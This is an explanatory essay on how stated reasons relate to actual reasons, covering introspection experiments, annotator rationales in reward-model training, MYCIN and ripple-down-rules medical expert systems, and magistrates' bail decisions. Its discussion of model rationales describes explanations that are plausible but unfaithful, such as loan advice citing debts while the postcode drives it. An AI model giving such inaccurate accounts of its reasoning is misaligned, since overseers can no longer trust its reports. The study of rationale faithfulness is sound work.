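# Stated reasons and actual reasons in expert judgment, human feedback and model rationales

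## How a decision was reached, and why it is said to be right

People can usually give reasons for their decisions, and other people act on those reasons. For example, a doctor tells a colleague why she suspects one disease rather than another, and the colleague adjusts the treatment. Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued over how closely such reasons match what produced the decision. They have found that people sometimes give sensible, sincere reasons that cannot fully explain their decisions, and sometimes report their own thinking very accurately.

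The question now arises in practice in artificial intelligence. Companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots) pay people to judge the models' answers, sometimes collect reasons along with the judgments, and train new models on the results. The models also generate reasons for their own answers. Engineers who built medical expert systems had already encountered a similar difficulty. When they asked specialists how they had reached a conclusion, the specialists tended to argue that the conclusion was right.

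A man views one flat in the rain and another in sunshine, and rents the second. He would have taken the first if the weather had been reversed, or if the second had cost two hundred euros more. Weather and rent are therefore both part of the *actual basis* of his decision, meaning the factors that would have changed it had they been different. When his sister asks how he chose the flat, he says that he disliked the first hallway, thought it over on the tram, saw the second flat the next day and rang the agent. This is a *process report*, an account of how he reached the decision. When his father asks whether the choice was sensible, he says that the flat is cheap and ten minutes from work. This is a *justification*, a reason offered to show that a decision is correct, whether or not it played a part in reaching it.

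Everything he says may be true, but if he would have taken the flat even if it were forty minutes from work, the short commute did not contribute to his choice. If he sincerely believes that it did, his reason is a *confabulation*, a sincere reason that does not match the actual basis. The low rent is also a justification, but it is part of the actual basis. His father cannot tell the difference from his answers. Those answers also depend on *elicitation*, meaning the question, its timing and what the case is compared with. He mentions his old landlord when asked why he moved, but names a difference between the two flats when asked why he chose this one over the other.

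### Reasons in training data and in model output

An *annotator* is a person who labels data or judges AI outputs. Often, she reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. The two responses and her verdict form a *preference pair*. Engineers use many of these pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores responses, so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of about 0.4 for A gives 60%. The engineers then train another model to write responses that score highly.

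This procedure does not require a reason. A reward model can learn any feature of the text that correlates with the choices, including features that no annotator would defend. If annotators tend to choose longer answers but say that they chose for accuracy, the model will tend to score longer answers higher. Some datasets record a reason alongside the verdict. A reason that a person or a model records with a label or an answer is called a *rationale*.

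A language model can write a rationale before or after its answer. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before the answer. Each piece of text the model produces depends on what precedes it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. It can also leave out something in the prompt that affected the answer just as much. A *self-explanation* is a model's account of why it gave an answer. The model usually writes it afterwards, when the answer is already part of the text it is continuing.

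People judge rationales by their *faithfulness* and their *plausibility*, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well a rationale reflects the actual basis of the decision, and plausibility is how well it convinces its reader. Suppose a model advises a bank against a loan and cites the applicant's debts, and the loan officer finds this persuasive. If deleting the debts from the application leaves the advice unchanged but altering the postcode reverses it, the rationale was plausible but unfaithful. Conversely, "I picked the first answer because it came first" might be perfectly faithful, but it would persuade nobody that the answer was good.

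### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

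Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for the cause of a judgment mostly infer it from shared theories about what usually causes such judgments, rather than recalling it. Knit, weave and sheerness sound like reasons for liking a pair of stockings, while its position on a table does not. They expect people to be "particularly blind" to order and contrast effects, because such factors seem outrageous as grounds for an opinion about quality. They add that people who noticed a position effect would correct for it, and the effect would disappear. An order effect that remains in a set of judgments is therefore probably one the judges did not notice.

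The 1977 paper also reports an unpublished experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tests the idea of shared theories more directly. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such details would influence such ratings. The two groups' average answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated closely with the true effects of the details (0.94), but so did the guesses of the people who saw no file (0.98). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports had little relation to the true effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11).

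Nisbett and Wilson conclude from this that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could have guessed from a general description. This demanding standard is reasonable, but the experiment behind it is weaker than its correlations suggest. The correlations compare group averages, so they would hide the accuracy of a reader who was influenced by different details than most people and knew exactly which ones. Critics who reanalysed the study also faulted its statistical tests and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

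The stockings study has limits too, and Nisbett and Wilson name several. Shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may have been only one influence on their choices. And the studies don't show that people could never report such influences, even with coaching or an interruption at the right moment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings case rest on a mistake about what introspection should be expected to reveal.

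### Reports made during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept most of these findings but reject the general distrust that many readers took from them. In their model, a person can directly report whatever she is attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items. Some of it passes into long-term memory, from which people retrieve it incompletely. Recognition and well-practised routines leave no intermediate steps in short-term memory, so people cannot report those steps. They therefore favour asking people to think aloud while they work, or to recall one specific episode immediately afterwards. A request for reasons often calls for something the person never attended to, so she has to infer it.

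The wording of a question affects how strong the answer is as evidence. Anyone can say yes when an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", whether or not they did. It is stronger evidence if a person thinking aloud mentions, unprompted, that she is first trying to get X, because the remark is much harder to explain unless X was in her mind.

On this view, experimenters in many of the studies in the 1977 review asked participants for the wrong thing. One interviewer told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had, a question that invites a theory. Each participant had also experienced only one version of the experiment, so she could not remember comparing it with the other. Ericsson and Simon also object to the delay between task and question, but Nisbett and Wilson say that nearly all the questions came immediately after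 the task, often within seconds. The delay objection has little force against the stockings study, where the interviewer asked as soon as the shopper had chosen.

Both papers discuss a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning, and people who had also seen a useless hint credited the useless one. Ericsson and Simon point out, as others do not, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint, so those who left it out were people to whom the idea had come all at once.

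The best evidence that people's reports can be accurate comes from card sorting. Dulany and O'Connell had people state the rule they were following on each trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials the card went where the person had said it would. This is an easy case, because the rule is what the sorter is attending to. Ericsson and Simon concede that, for most of the judgments in the 1977 review, nobody had yet collected the kind of reports they recommend. An annotator who gives a verdict first and a reason second is closer to the shopper than to the card sorter. Thinking aloud might recover more of what she weighed, but if the order of the responses swayed her without her attending to it, she would not mention it.

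### Reasons made for other people

Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, think that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. The dispute so far has instead treated a stated reason as a report, accurate or not, of how a decision was reached. People justify themselves because they depend on cooperation, which depends on reputation, and their reputation suffers when others find their conduct foolish or unfair. They also give reasons to persuade listeners who do not trust them enough to take their word. Mercier and Sperber's earlier paper, *Why do humans reason?*, explained reasoning only by this need to persuade. In the 2019 account, private reasoning is a by-product of both uses.

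If that is right, people should mostly find reasons for their own side and settle for fairly weak ones until somebody objects, but be much more demanding about reasons that others offer them. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, cite group experiments on problems with a demonstrable answer, in which one member who has the answer can nearly always convince the rest. But Macchi and Bagassi found that people who had made a particular error in a sum about buying and selling a horse did not accept the correct solution until someone explained the step that had misled them. Mercier and Sperber reply, fairly, that this was not a group discussion. The result still suggests that a correct justification may be of little use to a listener unless it addresses her actual mistake.

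The theory covers the giving and weighing of reasons, and Mercier and Sperber insist that it does not cover human inference in general. A shopper who praises the knit of her stockings may have chosen them by some quite different mechanism and then used reasons to justify her choice, as people ordinarily do. In experiments on choice blindness, people defend an option they did not pick. Mercier and Sperber also predict that someone reasoning alone, without a strong intuition, will drift towards whichever option is easiest to justify. This matters especially for annotation, because asking an annotator for a reason could change her verdict on a close pair. Her reason might then be faithful because the request for it had helped her decide.

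### Changing one factor

A basic test does not depend on which of these accounts is right. An experimenter varies one factor at random, holding everything else constant, and sees whether the decisions change. The experimenter then checks whether the stated reasons mention that factor.

Reasons can fail this test in either direction. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. In another study, the experimenters showed a film slightly out of focus. The poor focus had no detectable effect on ratings, and most viewers correctly said it had not affected theirs.

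Suppose two hundred annotators compare responses X and Y. A random half see X first, and 60% of them choose X. The other half see X second, and 40% of them choose X. Everyone gives a reason, such as accuracy or clarity, and nobody mentions order. Setting aside sampling error, how many choices depended on order?

Let *a* be the share of annotators who would choose X in either order, *f* the share who would choose whichever response comes first, and *s* the share who would choose whichever comes second. Then *a* + *f* = 0.6 and *a* + *s* = 0.4, so *f* − *s* = 0.2. Since *s* cannot be negative, *f* is at least 0.2, so at least a fifth of the choices depend on order. The true share could be much higher, because annotators who favour the first response and those who favour the second partly cancel out. Both columns below produce the same 60% and 40%.

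| How the annotator would choose | Fewest choices depend on order | All choices depend on order |
|---|---|---|
| X in either order | 40% | 0% |
| Y in either order | 40% | 0% |
| Whichever comes first | 20% | 60% |
| Whichever comes second | 0% | 40% |

A reward model trained on the pooled verdicts would learn to score X and Y alike in both cases, because each response wins half the time. If the engineers had always put X first, it would have learned to score X higher.

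The test cannot show whose stated reasons were incomplete. In the first column, 60 people saw X first and chose it. Forty of them would have chosen X in either order, so they were right not to mention order. The other 20 would not have chosen it if it had come second. All 60 may have written that X was clearer, and this may have been true even for the 20. If X seemed slightly clearer to them and its position decided a near tie, they chose it because of both clarity and order, and their stated reason left out order.

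Counting the people who mention a factor is of limited help in judging whether people know what influenced them. A commenter on Yvain's forum post *the limits of introspection* complained that summaries of this research rarely state whether enough people noticed an influence to account for the difference between groups. Nisbett and Wilson made this comparison for one experiment. Students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced, and got ratios from 0 to 244%, depending on the word. Even a ratio of 100% would not have shown that the reports were accurate, because the students who reported an influence need not be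 the ones who were influenced.

To test whether order affects one annotator's verdict, an experimenter has to show her the same pair in both orders, but she may remember her first verdict and stick to it. An experimenter can run a language model each time without the earlier exchange in its input. This makes it possible to swap the order, repeat each version often enough to average out random variation, and compare any change in the model's answers with the reasons it writes.

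## Ripple-down rules: a medical system built from pathologists' justifications

An *expert system* is a program that applies specialists' rules to new cases. In the 1980s, a *knowledge engineer* usually interviewed the specialist and turned the answers into rules. The specialist's stated reasons therefore faced a practical test, unlike those of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study. If the specialist left out something that mattered, the program would eventually get a case wrong, and the engineer would have to ask again.

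GARVAN-ES1, a program that ran in Sydney, added clinical comments to thyroid test reports to help general practitioners manage their patients. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, says that it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and that its maintenance continued from 1984 until at least 1989. Compton (2013), in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, recalls maintaining it. Raising its accuracy from 96% to 99.7% took four years and doubled the size of its knowledge base.

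Menzies (1996) reports in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that the rules began as simple, separate pieces of knowledge but became complicated and confusing, and that the maintainers kept finding major new insights or conceptual errors. The laboratory equipment that fed the program did not change during the project, so new technology can't explain the growth.

Compton and his colleague Jansen blamed the way experts answer questions. In *Diabetes expert systems* (1990), they claim that experts "never report on how they reach a decision" and instead justify why it is correct. These justifications vary markedly with the context. They are accurate and adequate in the context where they are given, but cause trouble when an engineer takes them out of it. *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition*, a second paper they wrote that year, develops the philosophical side of the argument.

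Suppose a pathologist says that a patient's thyroid gland is overactive. If a colleague asks why she doesn't think it is normal, she points to the high level of thyroid hormone. If he asks why she doesn't think the patient is taking too many hormone tablets, she can't use the same answer, because the tablets would also raise the level, so she says that the patient has no prescription for them. Both answers are good, but an engineer who hears only the first and writes "high hormone level means overactive gland" has written a rule that will be wrong for patients who take too many tablets.

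### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN, an older program that advised doctors on infections such as meningitis, could already explain itself. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule that used the answer, which determined whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY displayed a rule about whether the patient had received corticosteroids. A third displayed the rule that the other two fed into. Under that rule, if a patient has bacterial meningitis and the evidence is only circumstantial, corticosteroids point to certain bacteria, with a weight of 0.4 for *E. coli* and 0.2 for *Klebsiella*.

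These displays are accurate process reports, because MYCIN did use those rules. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe call them accurate about part of the program's reasoning, since a doctor who wanted to see all of it had to call up every rule involved. They also point out that the rules often leave out causes that a specialist knows and a novice needs. For one serious infection, MYCIN recommended carbenicillin with a second antibiotic, but the rule did not mention that each drug makes the other more effective.

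Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found the same gap when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight, but MYCIN did not record the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before corticosteroids because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule earlier. Telling students that rule 535 comes before rule 543 would be a faithful explanation, but it would not teach them any medicine.

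MYCIN could display its process but not justify its rules, whereas Compton and Jansen's experts justified their conclusions without reporting how they had reached them. Clancey's group found that physicians, too, very often couldn't say why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that a well-practised routine leaves no intermediate steps to report.

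I doubt that this contradicts Compton and Jansen's view that justification is what experts can do, because the questions differed. Clancey's group wanted the mechanism behind a general rule. The maintainers of GARVAN-ES1 wanted to know what in the patient's results supported a conclusion, and it is much easier to point to something in a report than to explain why it matters.

Clancey later became a leading advocate of *situated cognition*, the view that knowledge depends mostly on the situation in which someone uses it. In his version, people create descriptions as they act, partly to coordinate with others and to reflect on what they have done, rather than looking up stored descriptions and acting on them. Compton heard Clancey lecture on this in 1988, while he was dealing with GARVAN-ES1, and wrote a paper for a workshop the following year. Compton took from Clancey the point about experts,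 and with it the idea that a program should store each justification with the case that prompted it.

### A frog, a leopard and a toad

The resulting method is called *ripple-down rules*. The expert reads cases as she normally would and adds a rule only when the system's conclusion is wrong. Richards explains the method with a set of animals, three of which are enough to show the main steps.

| Recorded feature | Frog | Leopard | Toad |
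|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | croaks | growls | croaks |
| Breeds in water | yes | | yes |
| Black spots | | yes | yes |
| Short back legs | | | yes |
| Suckles its young | | yes | |

The system starts with one default rule, which applies to everything. The expert first sees a frog, enters the correct conclusion and picks croaking as the feature that identifies it. Next she sees a leopard and picks its black spots. Because the leopard rule comes after the frog rule, the system will try it only on animals that don't croak.

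Then the expert sees the toad. It croaks, so the system concludes that it is a frog and never reaches the leopard rule. She enters "toad". The system retrieves the frog rule's *cornerstone case*, the frog for which she wrote the rule, and lists black spots and short back legs as features that the toad has and the frog lacks. She selects either or both. If she selects the legs, the system adds an exception beneath the frog rule: if the animal croaks and has short back legs, it is a toad.

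The stored frog doesn't have short back legs, so the system still classifies it as a frog under the new rule. Compton and Jansen describe a wider check, in which the system goes through all of its cornerstone cases after every change to make sure their interpretations are the same. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule, and corrections are added as exceptions or as exceptions to exceptions.

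If the leopard rule had come first, the system would have concluded from the toad's black spots that it was a leopard, and retrieved the leopard for comparison. The list of differences would then contain croaking, short back legs and breeding in water. The animal and the correct conclusion haven't changed, but black spots no longer justify that conclusion, because the leopard has them too. An expert who picked black spots to tell the toad from the frog would need a different reason here, while one who picked short back legs could keep hers, because that feature is on both lists. The comparison therefore limits which reasons an expert can give, but doesn't always change the one she chooses.

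"It has black spots, so it is a toad" works well as an exception to the frog rule, because the system then applies it only to animals that croak. As a general rule, it would classify every leopard as a toad. A knowledge engineer who interviewed the expert and wrote down her reason without the frog rule as context would have made this mistake.

The expert has to give a feature that the new case has and the old one lacks, and the method relies on her to choose one that matters. She doesn't have to say how she recognised the toad, which she may have known at a glance from its general shape. Finding out whether black spots were part of the basis of her judgment would require showing her a toad without them, and the method doesn't include that test.

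The system's own explanations are odd as a result. In Richards's example, the system reaches the panther rule after the frog and leopard rules, so it explains that an animal is a panther because it doesn't croak, has black spots and is black. The failure to croak is part of the program's actual basis for the conclusion, since a croaking animal would have gone down the frog branch, but no zoologist would say she recognised a panther that way. The explanation is faithful to the program, and it combines justifications that the expert gave on different occasions to rule out different alternatives.

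Real laboratory reports often need more than one comment, so researchers developed a second version of the method that tries all the top-level rules instead of stopping at the first that applies. This version classifies the toad as both a frog and a leopard. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (Kang, Preston and Compton, 1998) explains how the expert deals with several cornerstone cases. She picks a feature that separates the new case from one of them. The system drops every cornerstone case that this feature excludes and shows her one of the rest. She repeats this until none remain, and the finished rule consists of the features she picked to distinguish the new case from the cornerstone cases.

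Many later systems dropped the list of differences because with real data it grew too long for an expert to review. The expert instead chooses her own features, and the system still checks them against the stored cases. I think this changes what her answer can tell us about her judgment. A list can suggest a feature she had never considered, but one she names unprompted is more likely to be something she noticed when she read the report.

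### PEIRS and its successors

Compton's group first put the method into routine use in PEIRS, a program that wrote comments on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. PEIRS ran from 1991 to 1995, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method. A trainee pathologist wrote about 200 rules before the program went live and added the rest while it was in use, for a total of about 2,000. Kang and colleagues say that no knowledge engineer or programmer helped with the rules, although one set up the initial description of the data.

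The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments. A report could draw on up to 200 different measurements but normally contained no more than 20 results. A pathologist checked what PEIRS produced. Menzies puts its accuracy at 99% and says that it covered about a fifth of human biochemistry. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital's new information system couldn't send cases to it, so its retirement isn't evidence about the quality of the rules.

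Members of the same group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method. By the appendix's count, pathologists have built more than 800 knowledge bases with its software. The largest has about 16,000 rules, which its users added over several years. Users of a smaller one, with 3,000 rules, spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. Richards reports about one minute per rule, which doesn't increase even when a knowledge base has thousands of rules.

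That last result is the strongest part of the record. GARVAN-ES1 became harder to maintain as its rules became more tangled. The new method was meant to prevent this by keeping each justification next to its case, and it appears to have worked. But most of these figures come from people who developed or sold the method, and according to the appendix, Compton owns a small share of the company. None of the figures compare the method with another one on the same task, or separate the effect of storing the cases from that of letting pathologists write rules as they work.

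The appendix does describe one comparison, in which IBM researchers cleaned up Indian street addresses with ripple-down rules, a commercial tool and two other methods. All four methods did about equally well on addresses from the part of India that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole country. A reasonable guess, suggested in the appendix, is that the people who wrote the rules understood what an address should look like, whereas the learning methods had only picked up statistical patterns. If so, the rule writers' reasons contained information that the training examples did not.

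Richards cites work by Shiraz and Sammut, who applied the method to a flight simulator. Interviews would be of little use there because much of what a pilot knows is tacit, but pilots could still look at a particular moment in a flight and correct what the program did. *Paul Compton's home page* (Compton) lists a 2023 study of credit risk in which experts' rules corrected a machine-learned model on cases it had misclassified because it had too few examples.

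A rule separates a new case from the stored ones, but a later case may differ from all of them in a way nobody has considered. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes a simple safeguard in which the program warns its user whenever a case differs from those it has already processed, so the pathologist knows that nobody has yet offered a justification for that case.

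### How good the reasons have to be

If the expert always gives the system the correct conclusion, her reason might not matter much, since any difference between the toad and the frog will leave the frog's classification unchanged. Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing the human expert with a program, which let them rebuild the same system repeatedly with reasons of varying quality.

Kang and colleagues used three data sets: chess positions, tic-tac-toe positions and the thyroid cases from GARVAN-ES1. For each one, they simulated the expert with a machine-learning program that had learned rules from all the cases. The simulated expert gave the correct conclusion for each case, with a reason that depended on its level of expertise. With full expertise, it gave all the conditions in the rules it had used to reach the conclusion. With partial expertise, it gave just one of these conditions,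 which was also on the list of differences. With no expertise, it picked a difference at random.

Each system began empty and received up to three quarters of the cases. Kang and colleagues measured its errors on the remaining quarter and repeated this for nine random orderings of the data. A system that always gave the most common answer would be wrong on just under half of the chess cases, 37.4% of the tic-tac-toe cases and 22.7% of the thyroid cases. As the systems grew, those with full or partial expertise reached error rates comparable to those of rules that the machine-learning program derived directly from the same training cases, but those with no expertise did not. Kang and colleagues compared the error curves by eye and ran no statistical tests, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

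Poor reasons also made more work for the expert. The table shows how many stored cases they had to compare with a new case before the rule excluded all the stored ones.

| Expertise | Chess | Thyroid cases | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (average near completion) | 3 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Partial (average near completion) | 4–5 | 7 | 5–6 |
| None (highest number seen) | 12 | 19 | 10 |

The bottom row gives maximums and the others give averages, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Kang and colleagues also chose a demanding setup, in which every new conclusion was added at the top level and had to exclude as many stored cases as possible.

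The random reasons all described the case correctly, accompanied a correct conclusion, and separated the case from the stored ones. They failed because they were often irrelevant. In the thyroid data, 19 of the 32 conditions came from things like the referring doctor's comments, and most of these were false for any given patient. A rule that relies on one of them will handle the current case but do badly on later ones.

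However, a single relevant condition was often enough. On the thyroid data, with the older version of the method, an expert that offered one condition outperformed the expert that offered all of them, as long as it chose from the end of the list with the useful measurements. A rule with too many conditions may fit the current case so closely that it misses similar ones.

Two features of the study make the simulated experts look less capable than a person would be. Often none of the conditions in the expert's reason appeared on the list of differences, so even the full expert had to pick at random. The simulated experts also could not tell when a condition was silly. Kang and colleagues expect a human to do better for reasons like these, and I agree. But the simulated experts had also learned their rules from every case, including those in the final test, which makes them look more capable.

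A more basic limitation is that the study doesn't test whether a faithful justification is more useful than a relevant one made up afterwards. The simulated expert's good reasons came from the rules that had produced its conclusion, so they were faithful by construction, and its bad reasons were random. A human pathologist can give a medically relevant reason that played no part in her judgment, and Compton and Jansen think she usually does. The study didn't simulate this, so it shows only that a justification has to be relevant to be useful.

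### Whether experts never say how they decide

Compton and Jansen based their claim about experts on watching them during maintenance. Those observations are good evidence of what experts do when a program gets a case wrong, but they are weak evidence of whether experts *can* describe how they judged it, because the situation invites a defence. The pathologist is asked why her conclusion is better than the program's, and describing what she looked at first would not answer that question.

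This kind of observation can support "usually" but not "never". Ericsson and Simon would want pathologists to think aloud as they read the reports, before anyone challenged their conclusions. The card sorters are already a counterexample to the most general form of the claim, though their task was easier than interpreting blood tests.

The description of the commercial software contains some evidence against "never". According to the appendix, pathologists can add a rule quickly because, by the time one of them wants a new rule, she has already spotted the features of the report that call for it. She only has to select them, and sometimes add another if the system asks for one. If spotting those features is what made her disagree with the system, then by naming them she partly reports how she reached her judgment, as well as justifying it. The extra feature she adds on request is more likely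 to be a pure justification.

Even though her reasons change with the context, they may still be reports. Wallis and Shortliffe built a program that used a fixed chain of causes, leading from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, to give different explanations to different users. A user who entered a low level of expertise learned only that the gland's overactivity raises calcium in the blood, which causes stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the extra calcium in the urine. Neither explanation was false. An expert might likewise have one set of grounds for a conclusion and mention whichever part her listener needs.

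The growth of GARVAN-ES1 is weak evidence too. Menzies says that knowledge about an unchanging subject should eventually stop growing if using the knowledge doesn't alter it. The program's growth fit both a straight line, which would support situated cognition, and a slowly levelling curve, which would count against it. The laboratory retired the program before anyone could tell which was right.

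Menzies also cites an experiment by Catlett, who trained a machine-learning program on eleven problems, using either all of the examples or a random half. Using all of them made the program's decision trees 53% larger on average but lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point. Menzies takes this as evidence that experience keeps changing what we know. I think it undermines the argument from GARVAN-ES1, because nobody had to justify the trees in Catlett's experiment, and they still kept growing for small improvements. A subject with many rare cases will produce this pattern no matter how well its experts can report their thinking.

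Some other evidence in Menzies's review is more favourable to Compton and Jansen. In a study by Shaw, geologists built models of their subject and reviewed them twelve weeks later, and one understood only about three fifths of her own model. Steels describes an expert who could not solve a problem over the telephone but solved it at once on walking into the room. Both cases suggest that what experts can put into words depends heavily on when and where they are asked, but neither shows that their words fail to describe how they decided.

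A reviewer of Menzies's paper objected that the evidence for situated cognition was not convincing, and Menzies printed the objection and agreed with it. He found the evidence for the rival approach no better, because the studies of it were poorly controlled, and he called for an experiment. Skilled teams would build similar systems to the same specification, some mainly by analysing the subject in advance and others mainly by correcting the system's errors in use. Menzies would then record how many sound pieces of knowledge each approach had produced, and how soon. If that knowledge stopped changing shortly after a system went into use, situated cognition would be irrelevant to the people who build such systems.

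This experiment would be useful to engineers, but it would not test what Compton and Jansen say about experts. Correcting errors might be the better way to build a system even if pathologists could describe their thinking perfectly, because nobody can foresee every case. Vera and Simon (the same Simon who wrote *Verbal Reports as Data* with Ericsson) objected more broadly that they could not see what situated cognition predicted or what experiment could be done on it. Menzies replies that this objection applies only to the strong form of the view, which denies that thinking consists of operations on symbols. Compton and Jansen's claim doesn't need the strong form, and one could test it directly by asking experts for both kinds of account and altering the features they mention.

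By 2013 Compton had come to think that situated cognition was more useful as a statement of what people can do. He still held that people never explain how they reach a conclusion, but he emphasized their ability to tell one concrete situation from another. The second claim has much better support. Pathologists have drawn such distinctions for many thousands of rules, usually in a minute or two, and the rules have worked.

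## Stated weights and actual weights: magistrates, doctors and language models

Ripple-down rules never test whether the feature an expert names influenced her judgment. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested many reasons at once by collecting many of a person's decisions on cases that differ in several attributes, estimating how much weight each attribute had, and comparing these weights with the ones the person states.

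Suppose a woman chooses between many pairs of flats that differ in rent, size and commute. For each pair, the researcher subtracts flat B's value from flat A's on each attribute. He then divides by that attribute's range in the study, which puts euros, square metres and minutes on one scale. In the usual model, logistic regression, the chance that she chooses A is

1/(1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃))

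where each *d* is a scaled difference and each *w* is a weight. A computer finds the weights that make her actual choices most probable. This is the reward-model formula again, with a weighted sum in place of the difference between two scores. The table shows invented results for one renter and one pair of flats.

| Attribute | Range in study | Flat A | Flat B | Scaled difference | Fitted weight | Weight × difference | Stated weight |
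|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | €600–1,000 | €700 | €800 | −0.25 | −4 | +1.0 | −50 |
| Size | 30–80 m² | 50 m² | 60 m² | −0.20 | +2 | −0.4 | +40 |
| Commute | 10–50 min | 40 min | 20 min | +0.50 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −80 |

The products add up to 0.4, which gives her a 60% chance of choosing flat A. When the researcher asks her to rate each attribute from −100 to 100, she gives the weights in the last column, which clearly favour flat B.

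Researchers often measure how well stated weights match fitted weights by the correlation between them. Here it is 0.64, even though she named the least important attribute as the most important. The correlation is that high because she got the signs of the weights right, and almost anyone could guess that a renter wants low rent, more space and a short commute. If we ignore the signs, the correlation falls to −0.67.

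The fitted weights also apply only to the range of flats in the study. If no commute is longer than 50 minutes, she may never have had to reject a flat because of its commute, though she would certainly turn down one two hours away. Her −80 could be a true answer about flats in general, when the researcher meant to ask only about flats like those in the study.

### When the fitted weights are wrong

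Suppose the researcher adds the number of rooms, and it always rises and falls exactly in step with size. Weights of 2 for size and 0 for rooms then predict the same choices as 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. The renter may say she goes by the number of rooms while the computer gives all the weight to size, and her choices can't show which is right. If the two attributes are closely but not perfectly correlated, the computer will find a single best set of weights, but those weights could have been very different if the renter had chosen differently in a few cases.

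A researcher can avoid this by inventing cases where the attributes vary independently. Some of these cases will be strange, such as a huge flat at the lowest rent, and people may not judge them the way they judge real ones.

The formula may also misdescribe how she chooses. She might take the cheaper flat whenever the rents differ by more than €50, and the larger one otherwise. She could describe this rule perfectly and still seem to lack insight, because the formula would represent it as graded weights. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes such studies as comparing two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the person. If the two results differ, either attempt may have failed.

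### One cue out of nine

English magistrates often decide whether a defendant waits for the next hearing on bail or in custody. They can attach conditions to bail, such as living at a particular address. Most magistrates are unpaid members of the public, and a few are legally qualified professionals.

In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) asked 81 magistrates to decide 41 hypothetical cases. Each case had nine attributes, or cues, including the offence, the strength of the prosecution's case, what the prosecution asked for, the defendant's ties to the community, and the defendant's age, race and gender. Dhami used 27 cases, in which the cues were uncorrelated, to fit a model of each magistrate's decisions, and seven to test it. The other seven were repeats, to check whether magistrates decided the same case the same way twice. Afterwards, the magistrates ranked the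 nine cues by their importance to the decisions.

Since 27 cases are too few for a regression with nine cues, Dhami compared three simpler models for predicting whether a magistrate would grant unconditional bail or make a more punitive decision. Franklin's rule adds up weighted cues, much as a regression does, while Dawes' rule adds up unweighted cues. The third model, Dhami's Matching Heuristic, checks cues one at a time. If the first cue has a critical value, such as a serious offence, the heuristic predicts a punitive decision. If not, it may check a second or third cue, and if none has its critical value, it predicts unconditional bail.

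| Model | Correct on the 27 fitting cases | Correct on the seven test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Heuristic | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| Franklin's rule | 73.6% | 59.3% |
| Dawes' rule | 69.4% | 63.0% |

For 61 magistrates, three quarters of the total, the best version of the Matching Heuristic used only one cue, and 13 of them had ranked that cue as the most important. The magistrates' own rankings of the cues had little in common with the order in their fitted models, with an average rank correlation of 0.09. Only one of the 81 correlations was statistically significant.

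The 0.09 figure makes the magistrates look worse than it should. If a magistrate decides by one cue, the order of the other eight is mostly noise, and nobody could match it. The share who named the right cue is more informative. It was 13 of 61, or 21%, which is poor but about twice the rate expected from picking one of the nine at random.

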